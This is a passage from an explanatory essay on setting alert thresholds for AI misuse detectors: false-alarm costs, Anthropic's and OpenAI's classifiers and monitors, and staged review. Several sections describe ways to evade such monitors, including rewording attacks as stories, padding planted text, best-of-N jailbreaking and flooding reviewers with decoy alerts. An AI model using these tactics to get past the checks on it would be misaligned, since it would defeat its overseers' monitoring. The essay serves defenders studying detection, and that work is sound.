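Real traffic could give very different results, because 45% of the test traces were harmful and many of the harmless ones were difficult cases. At the same 5% setting, Iris flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another collection. That rate would mean about 5,600 false alarms in a million such sessions. Iris flagged about 19% of harmless traces from the security company Gray Swan, though this estimate is imprecise.

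Alfano and colleagues also tested Iris on 1,750 single requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Iris had a slightly higher average hit rate over the whole threshold curve than Kimi K3 and two other text monitors, but all three had higher averages than Iris at false-alarm rates below 10%. The curves therefore cross, and *Cost Curves* explains that when this happens, a single average over the whole curve can be worthless for choosing a detector. The better choice depends on which side of the crossing the operator sets the threshold after weighing missed attacks against false alarms, and few operators could tolerate a false-alarm rate above 10%.

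### Applying the rule to an emerging attack

To use the rule, an operator needs to know the base rate, the cost of a miss and the hit rate. For an attack that appeared last week, all three are guesses, and an error in any of them can change the answer. In the invented example, with false alarms at $50 each, the low threshold adds about $2.45 million in false-alarm costs and prevents $1.65 million in losses. With 200 harmful sessions instead of 100, it would prevent $3.3 million in losses and be worthwhile, but an operator could hardly tell which number was right before investigating.

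A detector's hit rate on old attacks is a poor guide to its hit rate on new ones. Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite known attacks as stories, and used another model to check that the answers were still harmful. At the same threshold, the selected probe missed 8.6% of the original attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones. Axelsson describes a similar result from a test of intrusion detectors for the US military research agency DARPA, in which hit rates fell sharply on attacks new to the detectors. The false-alarm rates did not rise to match, but Axelsson suspected this was because the test's harmless traffic had stayed the same.

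Sometimes a trivial change to an attack is enough to evade a detector. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the attackers' planted text, one detector's hit rate fell from 77% to 3% because it had learned to associate short text with attacks. The researchers didn't check whether the longer attacks would still have worked on an agent. Lowering the threshold helps only if the new attack still scores somewhat higher than ordinary use. If it scores the same, a lower threshold adds false alarms and catches hardly any more attacks.

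A threshold can also become unsuitable when harmless use changes. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that an agent used, to simulate tools that were new to the detector. With the threshold unchanged, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. Hiding some of the names during training largely prevented this increase. Another detector, trained on other subjects and then tested on banking tasks, caught only 35% of attacks at a threshold that should have caught about 80%.

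The false-alarm rate is the easiest quantity in the calculation to measure for a new attack, because the operator has plenty of recent traffic and nearly all of it is harmless. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold by limiting the share of harmless traces that raise an alert, and one advantage of this method is that it requires no examples of the new attack. But a limit of 5% may be far too high for a large service, and the operator has to measure the rate again whenever the traffic changes.

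The operator can then calculate how many more attacks the lower threshold must catch to justify the extra false alarms. In the example, the extra false alarms cost as much as 49 missed attacks if each false alarm costs $50, or five if each costs $5. Staff who cannot estimate the exact number of attacks may still be able to judge whether the lower threshold is likely to catch five more.

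## The case for lowering thresholds and the objections to it

An operator who suspects a new attack can lower the alert threshold before anyone knows how common or how harmful the attack is. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A missed attack costs far more than a false alarm.
2. The first signs of a new attack are weak, so a high threshold would miss them.
3. An alert only starts a cheap check.
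4. The operator has the capacity to carry out the checks.

If all four are true, the operator loses little by investigating too much. But any of them can fail.

### What misses and false alarms cost

Under the cost rule, the threshold should fall as the harm from a missed attack grows relative to the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic applied this reasoning on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model unusually skilled in hacking and biology. Classifiers check each request, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any they detect as risky. Anthropic warned at the launch that it had tuned these safeguards cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

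Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. It mostly affects low-risk work that could help attackers as well as defenders, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many such requests but still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

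Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company blocked almost everything in biology. Misuse could be catastrophic, and harmful research can look like legitimate research. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while staff built a more precise classifier. Blocking biology requests gave everyone else access sooner, and biologists lost little by comparison because they still got answers from the older model.

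But a false alarm can burden the user much more than the operator. The average of under 5% does not reflect how unevenly the blocks fell. A biologist would have seen them constantly, while someone who used Fable 5 for spreadsheets might never have seen one. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without switching to the older model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

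After a block, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back, and the original message may then cause another block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so users can trigger them with text they never wrote. In a few categories, including biology, customers pay for a blocked request even if the block comes before any answer. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest in those categories.

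A false alarm can also expose a private conversation. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps conversations for 30 days, and staff cannot normally read them. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of reviewers can read it, and the company can keep it for longer. An operator who considers only the reviewers' time when weighing false alarms will therefore set the threshold too low.

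How much a miss matters to a company also depends on whom it harms. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It tested less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws, so the method probably gave attackers little that was new. Anthropic was still unable to offer its newest public model for nearly three weeks. A company that faces this kind of disruption has a reason to set a lower threshold than the public would want, but it may have a reason to set a higher one for spam or fraud, where most of the harm falls on other people.

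### How Anthropic adjusted the settings

Anthropic made the Fable safeguards stricter before it relaxed them. By the time it restored the model, it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging.

In August, the company relaxed the biology safeguards. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, specified in detail the harmless uses it should allow, and retrained it on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the biology safeguards triggered a switch to an older model about 85% less often. Fable could answer many more questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model.

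The hacking safeguards stayed broad. In the system card (a report on the model's testing) for September's Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It also says the updated safeguards caused fewer false positives than those at Fable 5's launch, but it defines a false positive as a block on a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Blocking a hired security tester would therefore not count if Anthropic intends to block that kind of work, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

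Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that November's Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. If so, the drop came mostly from a better detector, because raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through.

When a hired tester and a criminal send the same request, no threshold can separate them. Anthropic therefore also lets organisations apply for access to a less restricted version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

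### Weak signals and missing ones

New attacks often look only mildly suspicious at first. Anthropic gives the example of trying many versions of one prompt, a tactic described earlier that it calls best-of-N jailbreaking. A detector that reads each prompt separately may give every version a low score.

How much a lower threshold helps depends on how far the attack's scores exceed those of ordinary use. Suppose the scores of harmless sessions and attack sessions follow bell curves of the same width, but the attack scores have a higher average. Suppose also that 100 sessions in a million are harmful. As in the earlier example, the high threshold flags 0.1% of harmless sessions and the low one flags 5%.

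| Attack's average score, in standard deviations above harmless use | Caught at the high threshold | Caught at the low threshold | Extra false alarms per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 91 | about 1,100 |
| 2 | 14 | 64 | about 980 |
| 1 | 2 | 26 | about 2,000 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 5 | about 10,000 |

The lower threshold adds the most hits when the attack's average score is two standard deviations above the average for harmless use. Such attacks score higher than most ordinary sessions but seldom cross the high threshold. Variations on known attacks probably often score this way, which supports lowering the threshold.

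In the last row, the attack scores exactly like ordinary use. The low threshold catches five of the 100 harmful sessions, no better than flagging 5% of sessions at random. Many attacks spread over several requests or accounts also score like ordinary use, so the operator needs to measure something else. For best-of-N jailbreaking, counting nearly identical prompts from the same account would reveal the attack without changing the threshold for single prompts.

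The same table suggests that a low threshold makes disguising an attack less effective. If rewording an attack reduces its average score from 3 to 2, the number caught at the high threshold falls by about 70%, from 46 to 14. At the low threshold it falls by about 30%, from 91 to 64. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its safety margin. It says many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow behaviour, so a successful one may let a user make requests within the margin but not the dangerous ones beyond it.

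Before Fable 5 launched, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it in a programme that paid for successful jailbreaks. They found none that worked across a wide range of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results concern all the safeguards together, so they don't show how much the margin contributed.

### Alerts that act on their own

A false alarm does little harm if someone reviews the session and closes the case, but many alerts affect the user immediately. Fable's classifiers, for example, switch models mid-conversation without waiting for a person to confirm that the request is dangerous.

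A score can be high enough to justify a check but too low to justify a block. If an unnecessary check costs $5 and an unnecessary block costs $50, the cutoffs from the earlier example apply, so a check is justified when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.01%, and a block only when it exceeds about 0.1%. This assumes that either response would prevent the loss. An operator can set both thresholds on one detector. Microsoft's *Rapid anomaly detection and response (Secure Future Initiative)*, which describes how the company protects its own systems, recommends automatic responses for "high-confidence threats".

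The operator can't always wait for a check, however. If a model gives someone instructions for a biological weapon, a reviewer who reads the conversation an hour later can't take them back. In such cases the operator has to block on weaker evidence, and the argument that false alerts do little harm no longer applies. The operator can still reduce the harm to legitimate users, for example by offering an older model's answer instead of a refusal.

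Users can report a wrong block only if they know about it. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against using the model to develop other advanced AI models. In a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because attackers can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be more robust. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and ship them quickly "with very few false positives". After complaints, Anthropic made the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

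Automatic penalties also give malicious users something to exploit. In a supplement to Microsoft's "bug bar", a list staff use to rank security flaws, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) describe trolls whose use of certain words leads an AI system to ban those words. The system then shuts out legitimate users whose names match a banned word.

### OpenAI's threshold for calling the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already banned her from ChatGPT.

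O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that staff had debated whether to contact them. Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

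A lower alert threshold would not have changed this decision, because the alert had already gone off. The decision depended on how much evidence OpenAI required before involving the police.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible. They now allow for the possibility that a user is about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account to the police. The company had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, so apparently before the shooting. She also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence, but not that it would lower them.

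OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported.

There are serious reasons to be cautious about referring more people to the police. OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account of the decision by the law firm Edelson. If one in 1,000 accounts with similar evidence belonged to a future killer, police would have to look into 999 other people to find that one. Many would accept this to prevent eight deaths, particularly if the police could begin with a discreet check of their own records. But the one in 1,000 figure is invented, and the true rate can't be estimated from the shooting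 alone. OpenAI would also need to know how many users with similar conversations never hurt anyone.

The case also revealed a problem that no alert threshold would have fixed. Although OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who return, it discovered the killer's second ChatGPT account only after her name became public.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Months before thieves stole customers' card details from the retailer Target in 2013, the company had installed a new system for detecting malicious software. The system detected the thieves' software and alerted a security team in Bangalore. The team passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The system could have deleted the malicious files automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off.

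*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) opens its study of alert fatigue with the Target breach. The researchers suspect that too many false alarms had made Target's staff sceptical. They surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that watch organisations' networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 staff from seven centres.

In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. Some worked in centres that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent said one in 100, and another said 50 in 200. The paper's title comes from an interviewee who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives."

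Many of these alarms were what one interviewee called "benign triggers", meaning that the detector had correctly matched its pattern but the activity was innocent. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. A higher threshold won't reliably remove such alarms, because the match is perfect. The operator has to add an exception or give the detector more context. The same applies when a hired tester sends real jailbreaks to an AI service.

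Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. The analysts in the two studies may have meant different things by "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues' own study is small, most of its centres were in Britain, and the researchers recruited participants through senior managers. It is good evidence that many analysts feel overwhelmed, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they miss as a result.

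In the field study *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly decided whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely justify the decision correctly. They knew researchers were examining their answers, which may have made them more careful than they would be late in a shift.

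Suppose reviewers at an AI service correctly judge 83% of hits and 83% of false alarms. In the earlier example, the high threshold produces 60 hits and about 1,000 false alarms, so reviewers recognise about 50 of the hits and mistake about 170 false alarms for attacks. The low threshold produces 93 hits and about 50,000 false alarms, so reviewers recognise 77 hits but make about 8,500 mistaken accusations.

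The lower threshold finds 27 more attacks if reviewers stay equally attentive. If alert fatigue made them recognise less than about 54% of real attacks, it would find fewer than the higher threshold.

A shortage of reviewers can have the same effect. At one minute per alert, ten people can examine 4,800 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which is more than enough for the high threshold but less than a tenth of the alerts at the low one. If the reviewers chose alerts at random, they would examine about nine harmful sessions instead of 60.

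Reviewers would do better to start with the highest scores. They would then see the same 60 hits as before and have time left for some of the weaker alerts. But an emerging attack is likely to be near the bottom of the list, where they might never get to it. They should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of the low-scoring alerts.

### Flooding reviewers on purpose

Attackers can cause alert fatigue deliberately. In the bug bar supplement, Marshall and colleagues list large numbers of false positives "meant to overwhelm administrators or monitoring systems" as a threat. Because reviewers can't distinguish the fraudulent alerts from legitimate ones, they may not get to the alert on the real attack in time.

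An attacker would need few resources to flood reviewers with decoys if the service gives each suspicious request its own alert. Four accounts that each sent one such request a minute could produce 5,760 alerts in a day, more than a team of ten reviewers can examine in a shift. A lower threshold makes this easier because the decoys need to look only slightly suspicious, which may also let the attacker avoid an automatic ban.

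The obvious defence against a flood of alerts is to combine those from one account, or those on similar text, into a single case. A flood from four accounts then becomes four cases, and the sudden burst is itself a reason to investigate. Attackers can respond by using more accounts and varying the text, which takes more effort. They can also hide a real attack among the decoys in the hope that a reviewer will dismiss the whole case after reading a few examples. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in some categories, makes a flood more expensive, but it also charges innocent users whose requests are blocked by mistake.

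### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, the US standards agency NIST released a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which sets out considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues suggest that organisations monitor what goes into and comes out of their AI systems for hostile inputs and unusual behaviour.

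Megas and colleagues mention thresholds once in the draft's table on detection, in a row about when to declare an incident. They advise organisations to "adjust thresholds" and keep explainable criteria for declaring an attack that uses AI. They don't say whether to raise or lower the thresholds, and the advice concerns incidents rather than alerts. For incidents that affect AI systems themselves, they say only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. The table also recommends human review when organisations use AI for defence, partly to avoid "noise chasing". NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026.

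Microsoft's advice slightly favours higher thresholds. Microsoft lists the work of tuning them "to avoid alert fatigue and false positives" among the trade-offs of anomaly detection, and it recommends tracking the false-positive rate. OWASP wants operators to weigh accuracy against usability and alert fatigue. None of these organisations recommends in this guidance lowering alert thresholds, either permanently or in response to an emerging attack.

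The lack of official advice to lower thresholds is a weak argument against lowering them. General guidance has to suit both a bookkeeping firm's assistant and a model that could help somebody make a weapon, and the right threshold for one could be badly wrong for the other. But an operator that lowers a threshold can't cite official advice to justify the decision, and should be able to explain its own estimates of the costs.

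### Permanent and temporary low thresholds

A permanently low threshold makes the most sense when a single miss could be catastrophic and the danger is unlikely to pass. The clearest example is people seeking help with biological weapons. Even then, the operator should keep improving the detector, as Anthropic did in August, so that it flags fewer innocent people.

For most other kinds of misuse, a temporary reduction is easier to defend. The risk is higher than usual for a while, reviewers can put up with extra work for a few weeks, and what they find can improve the detectors. The right time to end it depends on why the operator began:

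- After a launch, the operator can raise the threshold once it has a usable baseline and staff have examined the main new uses. Anthropic's use of Clio after it released computer use served a similar purpose without requiring an alert on each conversation.
- An election has a date, but false claims about the count may continue after it. The operator could set the end for when officials certify the result.
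- After a report of a new attack, the operator needs the low threshold only until it has a specific detector that works on new examples of the attack. The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report did this for one technique, though it added false alarms of its own.

An end date for strict settings matters because there will nearly always be some reason to keep them. Anthropic presented Fable 5's strict settings as a way to release the model quickly and promised to reduce false alarms afterwards. It did reduce them, but gave no date for ending the wide margin on hacking requests. It still tells users of Fable 5.2 to expect high rates of switching during cybersecurity work.

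The operator can also decide in advance what evidence would end the reduction. One way is to review a random sample of the extra alerts, meaning those that would not have gone off at the old threshold. If a fraction p of them are harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains no harmful case is

(1 − p)^n.

If a missed attack costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $50, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if more than about one in 1,000 of the extra alerts is harmful. If exactly one in 1,000 were harmful, a sample of 3,000 would have only a 5% chance of containing no harmful cases. An operator who reviews 3,000 of the extra alerts and finds them all harmless can therefore be fairly confident that the lower threshold costs more than it saves. At one minute per alert, the review takes about six eight-hour shifts. If a false alarm costs only $5, the sample has to be ten times as large,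 because one attack in 10,000 alerts would be enough to justify the lower threshold.

Reviewers' mistakes make the test less reliable. If they recognise only 83% of real attacks, they need to review about 3,600 alerts to reach the same confidence. The operator should also repeat the test while the risk lasts, because an attack may begin after a test ends.

A sample that contains harmful cases is also useful. In the earlier example, 33 of about 49,000 extra alerts are harmful, so a sample of 3,000 would contain two harmful alerts on average. Staff could search past traffic for requests similar to those and use the results to build a detector for that kind of attack. They can then raise the general threshold again.

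## Reviewing alerts in stages to cope with false alarms

Staged review lets an operator keep a low alert threshold without acting against many innocent users. A detector that uses little compute checks all the traffic and flags even mildly suspicious sessions. A slower, more accurate model checks only the flagged sessions, and people review whatever the model doesn't clear.

On the day with a million sessions, the low threshold produced 93 hits and about 50,000 false alarms. Suppose a second model keeps 95% of the harmful sessions and only 1% of the harmless ones.

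| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the first stage | 93 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| After the second stage | 88 | about 500 | 15% |

The high threshold alone caught 60 attacks and raised about 1,000 false alarms, so the two stages catch more attacks with half the false alarms. Reviewing the remaining 588 alerts at one minute each takes slightly more than one eight-hour shift, compared with 104 shifts for the low threshold without a second stage. If reviewers again judge 83% of cases correctly, they recognise 73 attacks and mistake 85 harmless sessions for attacks. Without the second stage, the figures were 77 and about 8,500.

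The operator could instead run the stronger model on every session. If it costs 20 times as much per session as the cheap detector, this would cost as much as 20 million cheap checks, compared with about two million for the two stages. At the same rates, the stronger model alone would get seven more hits than the two stages but raise about 10,000 false alarms.

A session that the first stage misses never reaches the better model in the second stage, so even a perfect second stage could find only 93 of the 100 harmful sessions. The first stage may miss many more sessions if the attack is new. In an earlier example, the low threshold caught only 26 of 100 sessions when the attack's average score was one standard deviation above that of harmless use.

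Sending the second stage a random sample of unflagged sessions as well would partly solve this problem. A 1% sample would add about 9,500 sessions a day, increasing the second stage's work by roughly a fifth, and would produce about 95 more false alarms a day. With the usual seven misses a day, it would find about one every two weeks. If a new attack caused 74 misses a day, it would find about five a week, enough for staff to notice that something was wrong.

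### When both stages make the same mistakes

A harmless session that the first stage flags is probably more likely than other harmless sessions to be flagged by the second. For example, both models may flag a toxicology student's question for the same reason. The 15% in the table does not account for this, because it is based on the assumption that the two stages' false alarms are independent.

The second model would wrongly flag 1% of all harmless sessions, or about 10,000. If its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the first stage, only 5% of them, about 500, are among the sessions it receives. The more the mistakes overlap, the more false alarms are left:

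| Share of the first stage's false alarms that also fool the second | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated mistakes) | 500 | 15% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 3.4% |
| 20% (complete overlap) | 10,000 | 0.9% |

If the first stage also flags every harmless case that the second stage wrongly flags, it saves computing but removes none of the second stage's false alarms. Precision is then lower than with the first stage alone at the high threshold.

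An operator can reduce the overlap between the two stages' mistakes by giving each stage different information or a different question. It can measure the overlap by running the second model on the random sample of unflagged sessions as well. If that model flags 10% of the harmless sessions that the first stage flagged but only 0.5% of the other harmless sessions, the two stages are making many of the same mistakes.

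### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe that reads the model's activations as Sonnet writes an answer. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange.

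The system then combines both scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. A strong enough score from the second-stage classifier can therefore outweigh the probe's. For example, suppose the probe's score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 that the exchange is harmful, and the classifier's to odds of 99 to 1 that it is harmless. The combined score then corresponds to a 30% chance of harm.

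Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", a test whose results don't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. In a million requests, that would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 flags, close to the invented example. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged requests were harmful. If only 0.01% of all requests were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 flags could be correct.

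The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, published in 2025, refused 0.38% of real traffic. The improvement since then is large, but a comparison of four later systems suggests that little of it came from using stages:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the prompt and the answer | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
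| One check on both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Smaller model first, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a larger model | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A single check that read the prompt and answer together had already reduced the refusal rate to 0.038%. Adding a stage hardly changed the rate, and replacing the first-stage model with a probe raised it slightly. The main benefit of the stages was that they used less compute. In the third system, a smaller model screened everything and passed about 10% to the second stage. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4, though a more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three by itself. The probe then reduced compute by another factor of eight because it uses numbers that Claude has already computed.

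The last system also has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but testers made about 198,000 attempts and found only one. At the third system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic set the first threshold in the third system so that the smaller model flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier tests. It set the second so that the larger model, used alone, would flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, the public set of chats. This division is sensible because the first threshold limits how many attacks the system misses and the second limits how many users it refuses.

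Cunningham and colleagues also found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a text classifier than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. These results suggest that the probe and the text classifier miss different attacks. They don't show that the two raise false alarms on different harmless requests, which matters more for precision. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

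### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI's first tier, a set of fast classifiers, has the simpler task of checking whether a message relates to biological and chemical risks or to cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). If any classifier flags the message, a second model reasons about which threat category, if any, the answer belongs to, and blocks high-risk answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published two months later, describes the same design.

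A topic is usually easier to recognise than harmful intent, so a first tier that screens for topic may miss fewer attacks than one that screens for harm. But it also flags ordinary biology students, which leaves nearly all the sorting of harmful from harmless requests to the second tier.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports these hit rates for the two tiers together:

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
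|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The test cases were deliberately difficult, so the hit rates for typical misuse could be higher. They included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and invented examples of harms that had not yet appeared in real use. The card gives no false-alarm rate or precision for the monitor, so outsiders can't calculate how many legitimate users it affects.

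The table also suggests that checks within one system can make the same mistakes. Assuming the overall rate counts a case as caught when the monitor flags either the prompt or the answer, it would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity if the two checks missed cases independently. The actual cybersecurity rate is less than one percentage point above the rate for answers alone, so also checking prompts adds very little there. One possible reason is that the same model judges both.

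For higher-risk uses of its more capable models, OpenAI adds a check while the model is answering. Classifiers read the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. If they detect possible harm, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm at the first step only makes the user wait briefly.

### Matching the response to the evidence

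Staged review lets the operator respond at several points and strengthen the response as the evidence gets stronger. Suppose a harmful user would cause $50,000 of damage. Each response in the next table prevents part of that damage but has a cost if the user is innocent. The figures are invented.

| Response | Damage prevented | Cost if the user is innocent | Best choice when the chance of harm is |
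|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a log | none | none | below 0.01% |
| Check more of the user's sessions | 20% | $1 | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Slow the account down | 50% | $20 | 0.13% to 1.2% |
| Restrict risky subjects | 80% | $200 | 1.2% to 39% |
| Suspend the account | 95% | $5,000 | above 39% |

The cutoffs come from comparing each response with the next milder one. Suspending a harmful user prevents $7,500 more damage than restricting the account, but suspending an innocent user costs $4,800 more. Suspension is therefore better than restriction only if the probability that the user is harmful exceeds 39%, which is 4,800 / (4,800 + 7,500). If the only alternative were doing nothing, the cutoff would be about 9.5%, so an operator with milder options should require stronger evidence before suspending anyone.

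In the staged example, a session still flagged after the second stage has a 15% chance of being harmful. This justifies restricting the account until a person has reviewed it, but not suspending it. Of the 158 alerts that one reviewer judges harmful, 73 (46%) really are. That is enough to justify suspension given how the example weighs wrongful suspensions against missed misuse, although more than half of the suspended users would be innocent. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and making unrelated mistakes, also had to judge an alert harmful, the share would rise to 81%.

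OpenAI follows a similar order in practice. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automatic review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI says it may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, restrict its access to advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or suspend or ban it. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests. A user wrongly considered higher risk could still use the model for everything else.

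OpenAI calls action against whole accounts "a coarse tool" because legitimate security work can trigger it. OpenAI may invite people doing such work to apply for less restricted access, which Anthropic also offers. This helps hired testers and biologists, but someone who loses an account for writing a crime novel needs a way to appeal. The UK government's 2023 guidance for developers of the most capable AI models included both graduated measures and appeals.

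Appeals also help operators find errors, because a successful appeal identifies a false alarm that got through every stage, including human review. The number of successful appeals will be lower than the number of mistakes, since many innocent users will move to another service instead of appealing. If the original reviewer decides the appeal, they may repeat the mistake.

### Finding a detector's mistakes by grouping its alerts

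Grouping alerts by topic shows reviewers patterns in the detector's errors that are hard to see from a single false alarm. If 200 of a day's 500 false alarms concern job applications, for example, correcting that one problem would remove 40% of them without changing the threshold.

Tamkin and colleagues used Clio in this way to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of conversations, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, and grouped the conversations by topic. They then compared each group's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

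The clusters where the measures disagreed were the most useful. In several, the classifiers flagged many conversations that Claude considered harmless:

- Requests for help with CVs and job applications. These contain a lot of personal information, which may have made them look like attempts to track somebody.
- Programming questions related to security or networks.
- Combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, a role-playing game in which players fight monsters.
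- Advice on choosing profile pictures.

Other clusters had high concern scores but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence, and 31% in one about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Even when the classifiers missed a conversation, Claude itself may have refused to give a harmful answer.

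A correlation of 0.71 means that the concern scores account for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters. It doesn't show how often the classifiers and Claude agree on a single conversation, because averages hide individual disagreements. Tamkin and colleagues also treated Claude's ratings as correct for this comparison, so if Claude and the classifiers misjudged a topic in the same way, the comparison wouldn't reveal the error. An operator should therefore also have people read a few conversations from clusters where the two agree.

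Once staff find a topic that causes false alarms, retraining the classifier on harmless examples from that topic is safer than exempting the whole topic from monitoring. A programming question about security, for example, can still be harmful.

### Turning a new attack into a specific detector

The same work can also reveal a new attack, and the operator can then build a detector for it. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the technology company Cisco does this for the filters it provides to protect customers' AI applications.

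Cisco collects reports of new attacks every night from research papers, security blogs and other sources, and adds its own findings. Software gives each report a priority from 0 to 5:

priority = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3.

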